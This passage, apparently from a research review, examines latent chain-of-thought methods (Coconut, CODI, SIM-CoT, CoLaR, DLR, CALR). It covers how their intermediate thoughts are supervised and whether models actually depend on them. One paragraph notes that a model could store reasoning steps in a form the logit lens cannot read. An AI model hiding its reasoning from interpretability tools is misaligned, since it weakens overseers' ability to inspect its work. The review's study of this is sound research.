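| Another problem's thoughts | 88.7 → 93.2 | 33.3 → 11.3 |

A random guess between two options would often repeat the earlier answer, so the levels in the two columns aren't comparable. The trends during training are more informative. The thoughts came to matter more when the model had to produce the number and less when it could choose between two options.

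This is good evidence for the incentive explanation, because recognising a plausible answer is easier than calculating one. Coconut also beat written reasoning on the two-option version (86.8% to 82.8%) but lost on the other (35.6% to 44.6%), so it did better in the format where its thoughts mattered less. Jin and colleagues are cautious about the comparison because they trained each version only once and the choice of wrong answers may have made some problems easy.

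### Adding targets for the intermediate steps

If an answer loss leaves the latent thoughts unused, an obvious fix is to train those thoughts on the steps they replace. Cui and colleagues call Coconut and CODI weakly supervised because neither has a target for each thought. They call SIM-CoT and CoLaR strongly supervised.

| Method | What the loss adds to the final answer |
|---|---|
| Coconut | The written steps that remain after the latent thoughts |
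| CODI | The teacher's activations immediately before the answer |
| SIM-CoT | The written step that matches each thought |
| CoLaR | The average of each group of tokens in the written solution |

SIM-CoT can extend either Coconut or CODI. A decoder receives one thought and has to write the matching step, which adds this term to the loss:

step loss = −Σₜ log p(step t | thought t)

In the employee problem, the decoder should write "600 × 30 / 100 = 180" from one thought. The next step is "600 × 10 / 100 = 60", so a guess like "600 × 60" would be penalized. The model doesn't need the decoder at test time. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a drawback of this design: the learning signal from the steps passes through the extra decoder instead of the output layer that produces the answer. A thought may therefore suit the decoder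 without being in a form that the answer stage uses.

CoLaR trains each latent thought to match the average embedding of a group of tokens, rather than to produce text. With groups of five, and counting each number or symbol as one token, the first target for the employee problem would be the average of the embeddings of "600", "×", "30", "/" and "100". The result, 180, would fall into the next group. The thoughts therefore follow the solution's text at a fixed rate, regardless of where its steps begin and end.

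*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) uses a simpler target. A single linear layer must predict each step's result from one hidden state, and training adds the layer's error to the answer loss with equal weight. In a graph task, the layer has 100 possible outputs, one per node, with no link to the model's vocabulary. A model could therefore learn to store each step in a form that the logit lens can't read.

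Jin and colleagues tested whether step targets restore responsiveness. They trained each of Coconut's thoughts to predict the first token of the category that its step reaches. For Tom, the categories would be terpus, then brimpus, then lempus. Responsiveness at the end of training rose from 10.1% to 29.6%, and accuracy rose from 89.6% to 95.6%, but the model still kept its old answer on most edited problems.

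### Fewer shortcuts, fewer alternatives?

Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision makes shortcuts less likely but limits the thoughts' ability to represent several possible solutions. CoLaR on GPT-2 fits this well, since heavy noise reduced its ProsQA accuracy to about chance and its sampled answers varied the least.

SIM-CoT doesn't fit this pattern. It gives every latent thought a training target, yet the same noise hardly hurt its performance on ProsQA. Evidently, a model trained this way can still answer without using its latent thoughts.

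The version of SIM-CoT in these tests is CODI with the decoder term added, so CODI is the natural comparison. On arithmetic with Llama, noise reduced SIM-CoT's accuracy more than CODI's, so the extra term may have made the model depend more on its latent thoughts there. But the term didn't reduce the variety of answers, and on Llama even CoLaR's answers were more varied than CODI's.

So the evidence for the trade-off comes mostly from CoLaR with GPT-2, which solved only 18.4% of the arithmetic problems. The general argument is still reasonable, because training on a target taken from one worked solution doesn't reward the model for keeping a second one. These experiments don't establish how large that drawback is.

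### Which targets work best

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of target more directly, using GPT-2 and the same arithmetic data for both. In one, a decoder is trained to reconstruct each written step from its thought, as in SIM-CoT. In the other, the thought is trained to match the average embedding of the step's tokens, which is close to CoLaR. They tried each target with a loss on the answer alone and with a Coconut-style curriculum that gradually replaces the written steps.

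| Target for each thought | Answer loss only (%) | Gradual curriculum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 or 18.3 | 31.2 |
| Average embedding of the step | 13.1 | 23.2 |
| Reconstruction of the step | 18.2 | 34.9 |
| Reconstruction, two vectors per step | not listed | 39.1 |

The curriculum made the largest difference. Reconstruction targets helped only when combined with it, adding 3.7 points, or 7.9 with two vectors per step. The optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, and clearing these at each new curriculum stage mattered almost as much as the curriculum itself, raising accuracy from 24.7% to 31.2%. Chen and colleagues think the old averages otherwise hold back learning at the new latent positions.

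Training the model to match average embeddings made it worse. Chen and colleagues say that averaging a step into one point loses too much information. As evidence, they gave a model the correct averages and trained it to answer from them, and it reached 41.2%. But that is only about two points below written reasoning, and 18 points above the model that had to produce the averages itself. The averages seem to contain most of what the model needs, and the harder part is apparently learning to generate them with a squared-distance loss.

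Chen and colleagues measured what the thoughts contained by freezing the trained models and training a separate decoder to recover the written steps from their thoughts. Models whose steps were easier to recover were also more accurate, and recovery was worse for later thoughts. They say that accuracy is strictly bounded by the information the thoughts preserve. A correlation across a handful of GPT-2 models is too weak to support that claim, especially as the best model had trained on almost the same reconstruction task that the measure uses.

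### Keeping the early lessons

Another option is to change what the model is trained on. Cui and colleagues noticed that after Coconut's last stage, the model had forgotten what it learned in the earlier ones. Given fewer latent thoughts than usual, it often went straight to an answer instead of writing the remaining steps. They made two changes to the curriculum.

**Reuse of earlier stages.** Each stage of training includes problems in the formats of earlier stages, with newer formats more common. At stage k, the share of problems in the format of stage i is proportional to i + 1, so at stage 3 the formats of stages 0, 1, 2 and 3 make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data.

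**Next-step targets.** In the early stages, the loss after the latent thoughts covers only the next written step. In the Tom example, after one thought replaces "Tom is a terpus", the model is trained to write only "every terpus is a brimpus". The original curriculum would also train it on the final link and the answer, lempus, at this stage. Leaving these out gives the model less practice at connecting the question directly to the answer.

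Reuse alone raised GPT-2's arithmetic accuracy from 34.09% to 41.06%, close to the 43.56% for written reasoning. (A later table gives the modified model's score as 34.09%, apparently copied from the original model.) With solutions written in sentences instead of equations, accuracy rose from 24.90% to 33.48%. But mixing stages doesn't always help. Aswal and colleagues' shuffled curriculum, which also brought in later stages, lowered GPT-2's accuracy, and the resulting model did better without its latent thoughts. Removing the latent thoughts from the 41.06% model would show whether its gain comes from better thoughts or from extra practice with written steps.

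On ProsQA, Cui and colleagues tested the changes separately and together:

| GPT-2 Coconut on ProsQA | Normal (%) | With noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original curriculum | 97.80 | 97.80 |
| Reuse of earlier stages | 97.40 | 94.80 |
| Next-step targets | 93.60 | 93.80 |
| Both changes | 93.60 | 4.40 |

They conclude that the two changes together remove the shortcut and lower normal accuracy by about four points. The model certainly became more sensitive to its latent positions. But its accuracy with noise was 4.40%, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so it usually stopped naming the correct option. It may have started writing an intermediate step, or the very large noise may have ruined its output. Swapping in thoughts from an edited version of the same problem would test the modified Coconut properly.

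Jin and colleagues tried replay, which is similar to reuse, by training on an earlier stage 30% of the time. Responsiveness didn't improve when all the steps were latent (9.3%, against 10.1% for the usual curriculum). When the model had two latent thoughts and wrote the remaining steps as text, responsiveness was 53.2%, again against 10.1% for the usual curriculum. Replay had preserved the model's ability to reason in text, which it doesn't use when every step is latent.

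### Choosing discrete tokens on purpose

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, respond in the opposite way. They think that continuous thoughts are hard to train because the written solutions that supervise them consist of discrete symbols. Their method, DLR, gives up continuous thoughts and has the model reason in a new vocabulary of 10,000 latent tokens. (Chang also led the work that described early thoughts as causal hubs.)

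To build this vocabulary, they render written solutions as images and convert them to vectors with an encoder designed for reading text. During training, each vector h gets a little random noise ε and is then replaced by the nearest entry c in a learned list:

chosen token = the k that minimises ‖h + ε − cₖ‖

A decoder has to recover the written solution from the chosen entries, so that the entries keep the solution's meaning. The language model then learns to produce these entries as tokens, followed by the answer, through ordinary next-token prediction. Every position now has a definite target, and reinforcement learning works as it does for text.

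A latent token chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry at most log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, slightly less than an ordinary word token. The model needs fewer tokens because each one covers more of the solution. On GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model used about 6.5 latent tokens where the written chain used 127. Its accuracy was 48.0% after supervised training and 63.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 81.2% for written reasoning. The model commits to one token at each position and learns from one solution per problem, so the design largely rules out superposition.

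The tokens are fairly readable. In one example, the decoder recovered 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540 for a runner's weekly distance, although it wrote miles instead of meters. In another, it changed the name Eliza to Ethan but kept the sums correct.

Readable tokens may still go unused, as they did when Wei and colleagues tested a supervised version of DLR. Their result may not apply after reinforcement learning, which adds a reward when a separate model can get the right answer from the decoded solution. That reward raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.3%. But the separate model also sees the question, so it may sometimes solve the problem without using the decoded solution. The reward also encourages tokens that decode to a good solution, but it doesn't require the answer to come from them.

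### Dependence without reasoning

CALR closes that gap by hiding the question from a reader during training, and the finished model depends on its latents almost completely. But forcing a model to depend on its thoughts doesn't make it reason in them. In the employee problem, a model could calculate 360 while it processes the question and then store 360 in every thought. Removing the thoughts would ruin the answer, and swapping in a twin problem's thoughts would produce the twin's answer. The model would pass both tests even though its thoughts only carry a finished result. RoT fails without its latents but works just as well with another problem's, so it needs even less from them.

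Wei and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They require the latents to carry a valid solution as well as affect the answer, and they train CALR's latents so that a decoder can recover the written steps. The decoded text recovered 74% of the intermediate values for the right problem and 7% for a different one, so the latents hold much more than a final number. But the latents were trained directly to encode that text, and the component that reads them could still take the answer from the last line and ignore the rest.

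Wei and colleagues also tested whether later latents build on earlier ones. CALR produces its 32 latents in four blocks. They replaced the earlier blocks with those from another problem, let the model generate the rest, and measured the drop in accuracy. They report that the later blocks depend on the earlier ones. This is closer to a test of reasoning, but accuracy could also drop because the swap mixes two unrelated problems. Changing 180 to 190 in an early block would be a stronger test, because a model that continues the calculation should then reach 250 and answer 350.
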